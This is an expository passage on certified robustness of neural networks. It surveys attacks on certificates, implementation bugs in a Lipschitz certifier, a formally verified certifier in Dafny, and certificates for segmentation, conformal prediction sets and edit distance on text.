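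Enlarging the ball to an ℓ2 radius of 9.8 would include the moved edge, but also many images that show something else. A better approach describes the change by its own parameters. Rotations of up to 10 degrees, for example, form an interval in one parameter, the angle, and a verifier can bound the network's output over that interval. But each kind of change needs its own certificate, and an attacker can choose a kind that the defender left out.

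An attacker can also seek a certificate for a wrong label. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but natural-looking changes to images, chosen to make a certified classifier mislabel them and issue strong certificates for the wrong labels. The move from (1, 0) to (3, 0) in the running example is this kind of change. The altered image lies well inside the region of a wrong class, so small perturbations don't change its prediction and its certificate is true.

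Ghiasi and colleagues stress that their attack doesn't invalidate certificates, but they warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. The acceptance rule that Mangal and colleagues describe doesn't protect against this attack, because the change to the input exceeds the perturbation budget.

### Faults in a reference implementation

Even when the theorem is valid, a certificate can be wrong if the program miscalculates the numbers. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the public code for GloRo and found three ways to make it certify inputs that are not robust.

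The most damaging bug was in the power method, which estimates how much a layer can stretch a vector. The method rescales its vector to length 1 at every step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary length. But if a layer's weights are tiny, the vector may be shorter than 10⁻⁹, and the division then leaves it much too short. The estimated Lipschitz constant is then too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

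To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This rescaling barely changes a ReLU network's output or its true Lipschitz constant. The code nevertheless reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 were certified but successfully attacked at that radius, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

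The second fault was in how the code handled ties. When finding the highest-scoring rival class, it should have excluded only the predicted class, but it excluded every class with the same score as the predicted one. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the code certified the input at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero.

The third came from rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round very small results to zero. For a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything.

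### Bounding the stretch from above

Fixing the faults would not make the power method sound. At every step, it estimates the spectral norm by how much the matrix stretches one vector. The matrix stretches no vector by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches that norm from below, and stopping early gives a value that is too small. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the estimate may never reach the right value.

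Gram iteration, which Blaise Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the spectral norm of a matrix, its largest singular value, from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, squaring the singular values each time. After n steps it takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and then the 2ⁿ-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so every step gives a valid upper bound. The squaring also makes the largest singular value dominate quickly, which tightens the bound.

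The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9. The power method starts from a vector halfway between the two directions.

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

After five steps, the power method still overstates the certified radius by about 1%. Gram iteration understates it by a negligible amount, but each of its steps multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix by a vector.

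### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration in a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Here the specification requires the certifier to be sound.

The program first bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between every two class scores. Certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

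The program uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Repeated matrix products would make these fractions enormous, so it cuts each entry to 16 decimal places, bounds the error this causes and adds that bound back. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for the root of x with the average of r and x/r. The program starts with a guess that is too high, and every later guess is at least the true root, so it can stop at any point with a valid upper bound.

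| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Points below GloRo's own code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 0.01 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 0.03 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 0.22 | 19 hours |

The unverified code was almost right on these normally trained networks, so its faults matter mainly when someone supplies a network or an input designed to trigger them. Verification also restricts the choice of network, because the verified program handles only fully connected ReLU layers without biases. It certifies 36% on CIFAR-10, about half of what LipNeXt certifies at the same radius.

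A gap remains even here, because the specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every layer. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed in 2024 that attackers can exploit this rounding in certified classifiers. Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about Lipschitz-bounded networks, including LipNeXt, which uses reduced precision.

Rounding can have a substantial effect in 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, a common format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. Rounding two scores of that size can change the margin by up to 0.06, while certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on a 1-Lipschitz network requires a margin of only 0.2. A sound certifier would have to bound the rounding error of the whole network and subtract that bound from the margin, which Tobler and colleagues leave to future work.

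### Segmentation

Guaranteeing that a single label stays unchanged does not suit some tasks. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel, and a user may tolerate a few wrong pixels but not many. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certify the share of pixels that stay correct.

Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. An attacker could change the prediction at any pixel whose radius is below ε, but probably not at all of them at once, because the perturbation can move the network's whole output by at most Lε. In the ℓ2 norm, this means the squared radii of the changed pixels can add up to at most ε².

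If four correctly classified pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.045 and 0.2, and ε = 0.05, three of them could change individually, which gives a certified pixel accuracy of 25%. But the squares of the two smallest radii already add up to ε² = 0.0025, so at most two pixels can change together, and the certified accuracy rises to 50%. The verifier only has to sort the pixels by radius and add up the squares until the sum reaches ε².

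The table compares this method with randomised smoothing of an ordinary network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

| ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz network, certified pixels | Time per image | Smoothing, certified pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.8% | 0.1 seconds | 83.1% | 62 seconds |
| 0.17 | 77.3% | 0.1 seconds | 84.8% | 63 seconds |

The speed suits a moving vehicle, but the radius is very small for images of this size. A 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image has about 3 million values, so random noise of 1/255 per value, less than many cameras produce, has a Euclidean length of about 7, or 70 times the smaller radius in the table.

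Massena and colleagues also tested a network that marks polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in images from inside the bowel. At radius 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that an attack cannot make the network miss more than 61% of the polyp pixels. At radius 0.3, the limit rises to 87%. These are worst-case bounds and the real figures may be much lower, but the guarantees are too weak for a surgeon to rely on.

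### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about correctness, which ordinary certificates lack. It returns a set of labels, rather than one, that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method scores how badly each label fits an image, then picks a threshold that about 90% of the true labels of held-out images score below. For a new image, the set includes every label that scores no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds on average over images, and it assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

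An attack breaks this assumption. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) restores the guarantee by raising the threshold. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and the scoring function has constant K, an attack of size ε can raise the true label's score by at most KLε. Adding this amount to the threshold keeps the true label in the prediction set if it was there before the attack.

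On ImageNet, with a target of 90% and an ℓ2 radius of 0.02, the average set contained 111 of the 1,000 labels and took 0.012 seconds to compute. A competing method based on randomised smoothing took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels, which guarantees that the true label is included but gives no information about which one it is. Even 111 labels are too many for most purposes. These smaller sets contained the true label for 97.4% of unaltered images, well above the target, because the raised threshold admits extra labels even without an attack.

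While working on a related guarantee, Massena and colleagues found a mistake in a proof published in 2022 and repeated in a later paper. The proof used the same data to set the threshold and to estimate how well the sets hold up under attack. They corrected it by using separate data for the estimate. Checking code against a specification, as Dafny does, would not catch such an error if the specification included the faulty theorem.

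### Text and edit distance

The natural measure of the difference between two texts is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Comparing texts position by position makes little sense, since one inserted letter shifts everything after it. Edit distance also reflects what readers tolerate, because they can usually ignore a typing error or two.

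Cullen and colleagues say that certificates should expand to cover edit distance. Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing to edit distance in 2023 by deleting random parts of the input instead of adding noise. On a malware detector that reads program files as sequences of bytes, they reported a certified accuracy of 91% for up to 128 edited bytes.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) limits the Lipschitz constant of a text classifier with respect to edit distance, so a single run of the network gives the certificate. On news articles, it certified about 39% of the test texts against one changed character and 14% against two.
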